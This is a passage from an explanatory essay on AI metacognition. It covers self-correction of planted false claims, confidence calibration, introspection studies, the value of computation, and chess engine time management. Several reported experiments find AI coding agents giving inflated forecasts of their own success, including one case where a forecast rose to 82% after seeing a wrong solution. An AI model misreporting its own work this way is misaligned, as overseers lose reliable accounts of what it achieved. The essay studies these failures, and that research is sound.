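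A model can get the right answer without flagging a false claim. Without any copy, Qwen reached the right final answer on 76.7% of the maths problems and Llama on 70.0%, although they flagged few or none of the false claims. They had worked out the right value without mentioning the error. No label significantly changed either model's final accuracy. With the memory label, Llama flagged 86.7% of the claims but got only 56.7% of the answers right. With the calculator label, it flagged 3.3% of the claims and got 86.7% of the answers right. With only 30 problems, differences of this size could be chance, but there is no sign that more flagging led to better answers.

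In a separate test, Chen and colleagues planted false claims in problems that the models had previously solved. Qwen adopted the claim as its final answer about 83% of the time when it appeared in Qwen's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came only from outside. This suggests that the source of a claim can affect a model's answers as well as what it flags. But Qwen lost most of its resistance to outside claims when the researchers simply told it to treat the memory block as true and not to verify it. It then adopted the claim 70% of the time.

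### Does it help to know that the text is yours?

Chen and colleagues think that training gives models a lot of practice in responding to other people's messages but little in finding and rejecting statements in their own reasoning. When a copy of such a statement arrives in a message from outside, the model can respond to it as it would to any other message. On this view, a model can correct its own text without a self-concept, by treating the text like anyone else's.

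However, the experiment doesn't cleanly compare text presented as the model's own with text presented as someone else's, because a memory block could easily be the model's own record. When the researchers replaced the word "memory" with a meaningless tag but left the copy in the same kind of system message, Qwen flagged only 30% of the claims, about as many as when they put the copy in plain brackets. So the meaning of the label mattered, as well as the placement of the text outside the model's reasoning.

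*Who Flips?* (2026) better isolates the effect of ownership. It showed seven models an argument against their answer and varied only whether the argument was presented as the model's own earlier reasoning. All seven changed their answers more often when told the argument was theirs, by 7.1 percentage points on average, though for two the difference was less than one point. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer made these models more confident in it and reluctant to change it. Marking text as a model's own can therefore make the model trust it too much.

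Training can probably remove much of this disadvantage. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the false claim in all 57 trials that Chen and colleagues ran, whatever the label. But reasoning training is not always enough. Qwen3-30B flagged 53.3% of the claims when they appeared in its own reasoning and 83.3% when a copy appeared in a memory block. All these models have at least a thin self-concept, so the experiments can't show directly how well a model without one would correct itself.

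A record of authorship should help in one case. Suppose a model calculates an answer, saves it in a file, and later finds the file and calculates the same answer again. If it takes the file for an independent source, it will be too confident, because the same faulty method could have produced both answers. To avoid this, it needs to know that the two answers have a common source. A label such as "produced by the same program as the current calculation" would be enough, even if the model did not know that it was the program.

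## When a model reports its confidence, is it describing itself?

When a chatbot writes that it is 80% sure of an answer, it is making a claim about itself, but the number may only reflect how hard the question looks. Researchers who study animals have a similar problem, because they have to work out from an animal's behaviour whether it is responding to the difficulty of the test or to the state of its own memory.

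### Monkeys and rats

In an experiment Robert Hampton published in 2001, a rhesus monkey saw a picture on a touch screen and, after a delay, could either take a memory test or decline it. A right answer earned better food than declining, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Crystal (2019) describes the results from one monkey, which declined more often after long delays. This alone is little evidence that the monkey was consulting its memory, because a monkey could simply learn that tests after long delays go badly and decline them.

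Hampton therefore made the monkey take the test on some trials. Suppose after a long delay it still remembers the picture half the time, and otherwise guesses among four pictures. It will get 62.5% of the forced tests right, and the same share of the tests it chooses to take if it goes only by the length of the delay. If it instead declines whenever it has forgotten the picture, it will get all of its chosen tests right. The real monkey did better on chosen tests than on forced ones, particularly when the tests were hard, so its choices carried some information about its memory on that trial. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys in later experiments also tended to decline when the experimenters had given them no picture to remember.

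Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to sort smells into two categories and then made them wait for a reward. The rats waited longer when the evidence for their choice was better. Suppose a rat should go left if a mixture contains more of odour A than of odour B. It will go left whether its noisy impression is 52% A or 80% A, but at 52% the noise is more likely to have caused an error. The rat can therefore get a confidence signal from the same impression it used to choose, by how far that impression is from 50%.

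Kepecs and colleagues found that many neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired at rates that closely matched a measure of this kind. They concluded that confidence can be computed with simple operations and may be a basic part of all decision-making. This is a very simple form of self-monitoring, since the calculation involves a smell and a boundary but no representation of the rat itself.

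### Proust and Carruthers

The philosopher Joëlle Proust calls this ability procedural metacognition. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), she explains that it relies on cues such as how quickly an answer comes and how many alternatives come with it. These cues produce feelings of ease or doubt, which guide what the animal or person does next, and the cues that have accompanied success gain weight with experience. This process doesn't require a concept of belief or of oneself, whereas conceptual metacognition does, because it draws on theories about oneself, such as "I'm bad with names".

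Proust's evidence includes experiments with young children. In one, three-and-a-half-year-olds learned pairs of animals and objects, took a memory test and rated their confidence on a row of smiling and frowning faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces after right answers. In another, three-year-olds sensibly skipped hard trials, and their skill at this was unrelated to their understanding that other people can have false beliefs. In a third, skipping and spoken reports were correlated, though the researchers had first taught the children how to put uncertainty into words.

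In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) gives a rival account of human self-knowledge, in which people learn what they think by applying to themselves the ability they use to read other minds. On this view, people interpret their own words and circumstances much as an observer would. The shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings fit this account well, since a bystander might have offered the same explanation. Carruthers also explains the animal results without metacognition, arguing that an animal can be uncertain and act accordingly without representing its uncertainty.

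Proust thinks some of this dispute is about how to define "metacognition". That seems right for the monkeys, since neither philosopher credits them with a self-concept. The disagreement about people is more substantial, and it suggests a test for machines. If a language model knows about itself only what a well-informed observer would know, its confidence should predict other models' accuracy about as well as its own.

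### Whose success does the confidence predict?

A high AUROC, the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, doesn't show that a model is describing itself. Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 100 questions. Both get 40 easy ones right and 40 hard ones wrong, A alone gets another 10 right, and B alone gets the last 10 right. Both are confident on the same 50 questions: the 40 easy ones, five that only A gets right, and five that only B gets right. A is confident in 45 of its 50 right answers and only five of its 50 wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.9. But A's confidence predicts B's success equally well, so it contains no information specific to A.

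In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for the part of a model's confidence that is specific to that model. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to reply yes or no to whether they could answer a question before attempting it. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics at two levels and scientific programming.

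If two models rank questions by difficulty in the same way but one is more confident, that model will answer yes whenever the other does, and also on some harder questions. In nearly all their disagreements, the more confident model will be the one answering yes. Moran and Whiting used this idea to estimate how much of the variation in confidence came from a common scale. On general knowledge questions, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation. The pattern was weaker for academic subjects and law. The method's assumptions did not hold for the mathematics and programming questions, and Moran and Whiting treat those estimates as exploratory.

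The common scale was only a rough guide to which questions were really difficult. On general knowledge, its correlation with actual difficulty was 0.59 across all questions, but only 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed those on which nearly all the models agreed.

Their more direct test paired models and measured whether one that reported it could answer a question did better on it than one that reported it couldn't. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the average for general knowledge was 0.037. Even this small relationship disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy. A strong model that usually reports it can answer, paired with a weak one that usually reports it can't, will produce a positive score even if neither model's reports distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

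Moran and Whiting also asked one or two models per benchmark the same confidence question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers to predict success. They compared this with the average confidence of all the models, and with a simple program that used surface features of the question and of the reasoning the model wrote while judging its confidence, such as the words "maybe", "stuck" and "guess". The table gives the AUROC of each.

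| Questions | Model | Its own yes answers | Average of all models | Program reading its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
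| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

An average over many models is less noisy than one model's opinion, so the crowd's advantage doesn't prove that the individual models lack private knowledge. The last column shows that on the law questions, Gemini Flash did slightly worse than chance at predicting its own success, while a program that mostly counted words in Gemini Flash's reasoning did well. Part of the program's success came from the question, since it scored 0.66 from the question text alone, and it had also learned from marked answers. Still, the reasoning seems to have contained signs of a likely mistake that Gemini Flash's yes-or-no prediction didn't reflect.

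Some of these models were among the strongest available, yet their confidence reports contained almost no information specific to the model reporting. A model can therefore answer hard questions well without being able to report which ones it is more likely than other models to get right. It may still have a better internal signal that a single yes or no doesn't reveal.

### Why mathematics looked like an exception

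On one set of mathematics problems the pairwise score was higher, at 0.072, and it did not shrink when Moran and Whiting compared models of equal accuracy. Nearly all of the effect came from pairs in which developers had trained only one model to reason at length. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it and then reported whether they had succeeded. This could raise the score even if the models had no accurate picture of their own strengths. When both models in a pair could reason at length, or neither could, there was no significant effect.

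Moran and Whiting exclude this kind of answer because they want to know whether a model can judge an ability without using it. But it is a perfectly good form of self-prediction when the question is what reasoning requires. The best way for a student to find out whether she can solve an equation is to try to solve it. Her forecast is specific to her because it comes from her own attempt, and she can make it without a stored opinion of her abilities. However, the forecast doesn't save her any work, because she has to attempt the equation first.

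### Training a model to predict its own success

Developers don't usually train models to forecast their own accuracy, so the poor results might only reflect a lack of practice. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, where accuracy means the probability a model gives to the right option. On question categories left out of training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers asked the untrained models to state a number but read the trained models' predictions from their internal activity.

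Yax and colleagues then checked what the trained confidence was following. On unfamiliar topics it was often closer to the consistency of a model's answers than to their accuracy. They define consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / log(M), where H = −Σ *p* log(*p*)

*M* is the number of options and each *p* is the probability the model gives to one of them. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option.

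Suppose a model has learned from outdated books that Jupiter has more known moons than any other planet. Asked to choose the planet with the most known moons from four options, it assigns 94% probability to Jupiter and 2% each to Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. The right answer is Saturn. The table compares this with a question on which the model assigns 94% to the right option, and one on which it divides its probability more evenly.

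| | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 94% | 2%, 2%, 2% | 0.79 |
| False belief about moons | 2% | 94%, 2%, 2% | 0.79 |
| Torn | 40% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.04 |

A confidence signal that tracks consistency can't distinguish the false belief from the known fact, and it ranks the false belief far above the question that the model has a reasonable chance of getting right. Asking again doesn't help, because the model will answer "Jupiter" about 94 times out of 100. KataGo made much the same kind of error when it evaluated its doomed rings of stones as safe.

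In science and medicine, where the test topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, were unlike those in training, the trained models' confidence followed their consistency more closely than their accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, even where it tended to give one particular wrong answer and was right far less often than that. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

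Yax and colleagues describe a model's ability to track its own consistency as first-person metacognition, because the model uses information about its own state. This ability appeared early in training and carried over to every subject. They compare the ability to track accuracy to third-person knowledge, because the model learns how well it does on certain topics, which a teacher who marked its work could also learn. This second ability appeared later and worked only on questions similar to those used in training.

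Consistency tracking is self-monitoring, while a learned record of success by topic supports self-prediction. Oddly, the record is more accurate, even though an outsider could have had it too, which fits Carruthers's view. But the self-monitoring was real and widely useful, because a competent model that answers consistently is usually right.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used a different method and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They made many copies of a model, each with small random changes. They asked each copy trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether it knew the answers. They then moved the model towards the copies that did best and repeated the process.

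Their score applies the d′ formula from psychology to these claims. It compares how often a model claims to know the answers it gets right with how often it claims to know the ones it gets wrong. The percentages below follow from their published results.

| Model | Trivia answers right | Claimed to know, when right | Claimed to know, when wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
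| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

After training, one model was slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at telling which questions it knew the answers to, though it got half of them wrong and Sonnet 4.5 got 93% right.

The improvement carried over to other question sets, other languages and invented facts that Park and colleagues had taught the models beforehand. The invented facts are the best evidence here of knowledge specific to one model, since a model could not use a sense of difficulty shared by all models to identify which fictions it had studied. This doesn't necessarily conflict with what Yax and colleagues found. A model that learns to report its own consistency will get better at judging itself on almost any subject,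 but will still miss the errors it makes consistently.

### Looking inside

Besides confidence, researchers in 2025 and 2026 tested whether models can detect and report other facts about their own processing, an ability they call introspection. It is hard to rule out that a model inferred these facts from the text. Philosophers say you have privileged access to something about your mind when you can know it in a way that others can't, as you know you are hungry without watching yourself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to language models. Under its definition, a model has strict privileged access to a fact if it gets that fact from its internal states and someone who reads all its inputs and outputs can't reliably work it out.

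Some apparent successes fail this test. One model seemed able to report its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Song and colleagues then asked models to write a "crazy" or "factual" sentence. As Aoki and colleagues recount, the models generally reported a high temperature after the crazy sentence and a low one after the factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Another model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as accurately.

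Felix Binder and colleagues have a stronger result. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that a model predicted itself better than a second model with the same information did. Binder and colleagues accept that the model may do this by simulating itself. If someone asks what the last word of its answer to a question would be, it may work out the answer internally and read off the last word. The reasoning models took the same shortcut in mathematics, but they wrote out their working. Simulation gives the model privileged access and lets it predict itself well, but the model only has to run and doesn't need a description of itself.

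An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues comes closer to showing a model describing itself. They trained models to weigh the features of a choice according to random numbers, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge about language models. As Singh and colleagues note, Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models may have stored facts about their own habits during training, rather than observing themselves as they choose.

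Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences with labels computed from its internal activity, and found that it could predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, using only the representation of the words before the network had processed them. These classifiers did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy dropped close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

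Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their internal activity on request. But a model can raise an internal measure of morality by writing a kind sentence. Aoki and colleagues removed this option by making the model repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and giving it a score after each repetition based on its internal activity. In their main example, a measure of positive feeling drifted upwards whether the score rewarded positive activity, negative activity or nothing in particular. Across four models and three sets of sentences, the significant effects they found were small and inconsistent.

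In the best-known introspection experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic (2025) added a pattern of activity representing a concept inside a Claude model and asked whether the model noticed anything. It sometimes did. This passes the test of privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the change. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the ability fragile in their survey. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect that something is odd but cannot identify the concept.

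Singh and colleagues tested whether the models were detecting tampering or only an unusual internal state. Lindsey's design could not separate the two, because the model's state was unusual whenever someone had tampered with it and normal otherwise. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody directly altered its internal activity. Four open models often reported tampering on these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish tampering from the effects of the prompt. Lindsey's Claude model might do better, but Singh and colleagues could not test it because it is not available outside Anthropic.

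They conclude that there is no good evidence yet that models represent their own states as states. They point out that an alarm that goes off when internal activity exceeds some threshold would detect tampering without representing that activity as the model's own state. This objection is important for claims about machine awareness. It matters less for reasoning, because such an alarm is already a form of self-monitoring, and a solver that checked its work whenever the alarm went off could benefit from it as much as the rats benefit from theirs.

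### When the "I" would matter

Proust's earlier paper *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?* (2003) allows that a species able to think about minds can redescribe its own monitoring in mental terms, as when a person turns a feeling of doubt into "I'm not sure". Language models learn such sentences from human text, so the word "I" in a model's confidence report is no evidence that a self-concept helped to produce the confidence score. None of these experiments required a model to know which system it was.

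In a different experiment, researchers could give a model a list of the errors that several named models tend to make, without telling it which one it is. If it became less confident on exactly the questions where its own listed errors apply, it would be using a self-concept to make its confidence more accurate. The model with the false belief about moons would benefit most from such a list, since its own signals don't reveal the mistake. But an engineer with the same list could lower the model's confidence on those questions directly, without the model needing to know which one it was.

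## Must a reasoner with limited time model its own thinking?

A reasoner can use its confidence to decide whether to answer now or keep thinking. More thinking can prevent mistakes, but it takes time and often money, and the reasoner has to stop at some point to be useful. To choose well, it seems to need some idea of what further thought would achieve.

### What more thinking is worth

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program should choose which lines to examine by how much each is likely to improve its move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later turned this into a general theory. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, define as the expected improvement in a decision from further computing, minus the cost of that computing. For a single computation:

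value of computation = (expected worth of the best choice afterwards) − (expected worth of the best choice now) − cost

Suppose move A is worth 10 points, and move B is worth either 4 or 14 with equal chance. B is worth 9 on average, so a player who doesn't think should choose A and get 10. If thinking would reveal B's value, the player would choose B when it is worth 14 and A otherwise. The average result would be (14 + 10)/2 = 12, so thinking is worthwhile if the time it takes loses the player less than 2 points.

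Thinking has value only if it might change the choice. If B were worth 4 or 9, the player would choose A either way. If B were worth 9.9 or 10.1, learning its exact value would gain the player only 0.05 points on average, even if the decision felt hard.

### Forecasting your own analysis

The example assumes that the player's analysis is always right. Suppose it is right only 80% of the time. When it gives B a value of 14, B is worth 12 on average (0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4), so the player should choose B in that case and A otherwise. The average result is then 11, a gain of 1 point from thinking, before accounting for the time it takes. In general, if the analysis is right a fraction *r* of the time, following it gains 5*r* − 3 points.

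A player who wrongly believes that this 80% analysis is perfect will give up as many as 2 points for thinking that gains only 1. If the analysis is right only half the time, following it gives 9.5 points on average, which is less than choosing A without thinking, even before deducting points for the time spent. The calculation therefore requires players to predict how accurate their analysis will be, and a bad prediction can leave them worse off than if they had skipped the calculation.

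The best argument from limited time for a self-model comes from *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989), which calculates the value of a search step from "a model of the base-level problem-solver". Russell and Wefald used this method in an Othello program that soundly beat one using alpha-beta search, the classic method in chess engines, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions in the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

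A reasoner's model of its own thinking can be crude. Russell and Wefald's program evaluated each search step as if it would be the last, although they showed that this assumption is wrong in general. Hay, Russell and colleagues explain in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that such a rule tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one step. Suppose a reasoner must choose between A, worth 12, and B, worth 4 plus two bonuses that are each equally likely to be 0 or 5. Finding that one bonus is 5 raises B's expected worth only to 11.5, so a rule that looks one step ahead stops before calculating either bonus. But B is worth 14 if both bonuses are 5, which happens a quarter of the time. A reasoner that calculates the first bonus, and the second only if the first is 5, gains an average of half a point from an average of one and a half calculations. This is worthwhile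 if the time each calculation takes is worth less than a third of a point.

A reasoner may not even need to track how long it has been thinking to decide well when to stop. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, with a small fixed penalty for each simulation. Whenever its simulated successes and failures are equal, it has no more information about that option than it did at the start, so if another simulation was worth the penalty then, it still is. The best stopping rule depends only on the difference between successes and failures.

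### Thinking about whether to think

Working out the value of thinking also takes thought, so each decision about how to decide seems to require another one. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, imagines a choice between a certain $100 and an option that pays $200 unless a particular 500-digit number is prime. You could guess or test the number. But you may not know how hard the test would be, so you might first look for a good method, and before that decide how long to spend looking.

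In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian say that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. Suppose an agent loses 0.5 points each time it thinks about a problem, and thinking gains it 2 points on half of all problems and nothing on the rest. An agent that always thinks nets an average of 0.5 points per problem. One that could tell which problems thinking would help with, without losing any points to find out, would net 0.75. If finding out uses up 0.1 points per problem, it still nets 0.65, but if it uses up 0.3, it nets only 0.45 and would do better to always think.

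The usual way to stop the regress is to have a top level that the agent doesn't think about. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) divides an agent's time between planning how to solve a problem and solving it, and treats the time needed to make that division as a constant. *Defeasible Decisions* (Loui, 1989) accepts that the highest level of reasoning will be less than optimal. Russell and Subramanian instead have the designer work out which whole program would perform best on a given machine, and that program might not reason about its own reasoning at all.

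Lipman's solution is a proof that if you keep adding levels, infinitely many if necessary, you reach a description that already includes every way of thinking further. The agent then takes the option that looks best to it. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that such descriptions have little to do with the problems real agents face. But Lipman intends the levels as a tool for the theorist and doesn't suppose that the agent works through them. So even on his account, a reasoner doesn't need an infinite series of self-models.

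An agent can also learn how much thinking usually helps. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes doing this offline by analysing earlier attempts at problems. Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate the value of computation in three kinds of task: deciding when to stop, dividing effort among options, and planning. Its choices were close to optimal in all three. In a simulated emergency, the method was worth using even after they counted the time it took. Such an estimate is self-prediction, since it summarises how much the agent's computing tends to help, but using it can be as simple as comparing two numbers.

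### How a chess engine spends its clock

Chess engines face this problem on every move, because they lose if their time runs out. The simplest rules for allocating time use no information about the search. blunders_engine's *timeman.rs* gives each move a fifteenth of the remaining time, so with 15 minutes left the engine searches for one minute, whether the position is trivial or critical.

Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, uses a more elaborate method. Its 2025 code sets a target time and a maximum time for each move, based on little more than the clock and the move number. It then searches in rounds, each deeper than the last, and adjusts the target after each round. The table applies Stockfish's formulas to two positions with a target of 10 seconds, assuming that the best move had not settled during the previous search.

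| | Quiet position | Position going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Steady: × 0.58 | Falling fast: × 1.68 |
| Best move | Same for more than eight rounds: × 0.67 | Changed more recently: × 1.42 |
| Recent changes of best move, per processor thread | None: × 0.99 | 0.5: × 1.92 |
| Time allowed | 3.9 seconds | 45.6 seconds |

Stockfish can also stop early if it has spent about 97% of its effort on one move. These numbers are a form of self-monitoring because they track how the search is going, but they don't forecast what more searching would find. If two equally good moves keep alternating as the top choice, the engine will spend extra time on a decision that hardly matters. A good estimate of the value of computation would avoid this.

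The forecasting happens outside the engine, when developers test which rules win games. NextChessMove's *Simplify time management* records such a test for an older Stockfish rule about changes in the best move. A simpler version scored 50.3% against the existing one over 30,800 games and 50.1% over another 61,664, so the developers could simplify the rule without weakening the engine. Stockfish thus benefits from knowledge about its search that isn't explicitly represented in the engine.

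Some engines do make forecasts. Leela Chess Zero's *PR1195*, an older design note for an engine modelled on AlphaZero, describes budgeting time by the number of moves left in the game and the engine's own search speed. People seem to allocate time sensibly too. In a 2025 study described in a Lichess blog post, Russek and colleagues used 12.5 million online games to compare players' thinking time with how much a deeper Stockfish search improved on a very shallow one. They concluded that the time people spend reflects the value of computation. Players could do this by following a feeling that a position is tricky, without estimating anything.

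AlphaZero is the clearest evidence that strong reasoning doesn't depend on calculating the value of further thought. In the matches that Silver and colleagues reported in 2017, it had a fixed minute per move and chose which moves to explore using a rule from the mathematics of slot machines. Hay and colleagues point out that such rules suit a gambler, who loses money on every bad pull, better than a program, which loses only time when it considers a bad move. In their Go experiments, rules based on the value of computation did better than a standard slot-machine rule. AlphaZero still became superhuman with a rule of the slot-machine type, so modelling the value of thought saves computing but isn't essential.

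None of these engines needs a self-concept to manage its time. *Metareasoning*, an introduction to the field, suggests that a complete cognitive system, if truly intelligent, will have "some conception of self" that controls its reasoning and coordinates it with others. Coordination is a better reason than control to expect a self-concept, because an agent can stop a search without representing whose search it is, but it has to know which part of a shared problem is its own.

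### How language models decide when to stop

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts until it produces a marker that ends them, so it decides how long to think the same way it chooses its next word. People usually limit this thinking. In the experiments below, for example, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran GPT-5.1 at "medium" effort.

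Training can teach a model roughly when more computation is worthwhile, without the model calculating its value. Suppose developers give 1 point for a right answer and subtract 0.02 points per thousand tokens. Writing another 5,000 tokens then raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points. Over many problems, training favours stopping when more text would no longer raise the expected score. The model might do this by tracking its progress, or by learning which kinds of problem need long answers.

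A habit of stopping sensibly on each problem may work only up to a point. When a model has to divide limited time among several problems, it also has to predict where its effort will help most. Liu and colleagues report in their survey of metacognition that language models are generally poor at dividing limited effort among problems.

### Contracts worth a dollar

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can choose which tasks to attempt. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Before each decision, the model could see the results of its earlier contracts and estimated its chance of success. If it accepted, it earned $1 for working code and lost $1 for code that failed. It could solve half the tasks, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one that always chose correctly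 would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

The models' decisions were sensible given their estimates. Each model accepted contracts above a fairly consistent threshold, and all were somewhat risk-averse. But they overestimated their chances of success. If a model estimates its chance at 80%, its expected profit on a contract is 60 cents (0.80 − 0.20). If its real chance is 50%, the expected profit is actually zero.

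Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more without getting any better at telling which tasks it could do. To see how, suppose a model is offered 100 contracts, of which it can solve 50, and each success earns $1 while each failure loses $1. Accepting all 100 earns nothing. If 35 of the 50 contracts it is most confident about are solvable, accepting only those 50 earns 35 − 15 = $20. The model ranks the tasks the same way in both cases and changes only its threshold for accepting them.

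The contracts didn't test whether a model's confidence is specific to that model, because Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that either every model they had tested could solve or none could. A model with a good general sense of difficulty would have earned the full profit. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, because a model that could reason first might have solved the task before estimating its chances, so their results show how well models judge a task before trying it.

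In a separate experiment, the models tried to fix bugs in real software and updated their estimates of success after every action. Reasoning was allowed this time, but reasoning models forecast their success no better than the others, and sometimes worse. Several Claude models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that solved more tasks were not generally better at predicting which ones they would solve.

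### A hundred coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks, which required changes to about four files and 107 lines of code on average. Three models each attempted 100 of them. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code. In one version, the researchers told this copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

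| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after seeing the code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after seeing the code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not help the models tell successes from failures. It may have made them slightly worse at it, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the models became more confident because the code looked plausible. In one case, a model forecast a 45% chance of success before the work began and 82% after seeing the finished solution, which was wrong.

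Forecasts made during a task are the most relevant to deciding when to stop. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark. The estimates fell by similar amounts on the tasks it went on to solve, so the drop is not good evidence that Claude had recognised it was failing. A program that abandoned tasks when confidence dropped would have abandoned some that Claude went on to solve.

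These results support doubts that reasoning needs an accurate self-model. The agents solved between a fifth and a third of a set of difficult engineering tasks, even though forecasts of their own success were badly wrong. But the agents doing the work never received those forecasts, so the experiment can't show how many more tasks they would have solved with good ones. The brain-damaged patients who performed normally at judging dots also had no use for their confidence in that task.

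Acting on poor forecasts can lose money. Suppose GPT-5.2-Codex had accepted all 100 tasks under the dollar contracts, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. Its average forecast before starting was 70%, which implied a $40 profit, but it would have lost $30. An accurate estimate of its overall success rate, about 35%, would have been enough to avoid the loss, because it could have declined every task. To earn the $35 available from the tasks it could solve, it would have had to identify them in advance, and its AUROC of 0.62 means its forecasts only weakly distinguished them from the rest. Newer models may forecast better, but these models were already capable programmers when they made these mistakes.

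## Must a planner predict its own later choices?

The value of a first step usually depends on what the planner does next. A planner could assume it will make the best choice at every later step, or it could predict what it will actually do. A standard example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning shows that these two approaches can produce different plans.

An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns and must reach the bottom-right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move. O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control* gives the usual penalty for stepping off the cliff as 100 points and a return to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top row takes 17. The agent moves in a random direction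 10% of the time so that it tries moves it would otherwise skip.

Two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA (short for state, action, reward, state, action), estimate a value Q(s, a) for making move *a* from square *s*. After each move, they adjust the estimate:

Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA: new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

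Here *r* is the reward, s′ is the next square, α sets the learning speed, and γ sets how much later rewards count (fully, in this example). Q-learning uses the value of the best move from s′, while SARSA uses the value of a′, the move the agent makes next, even if that move is random.

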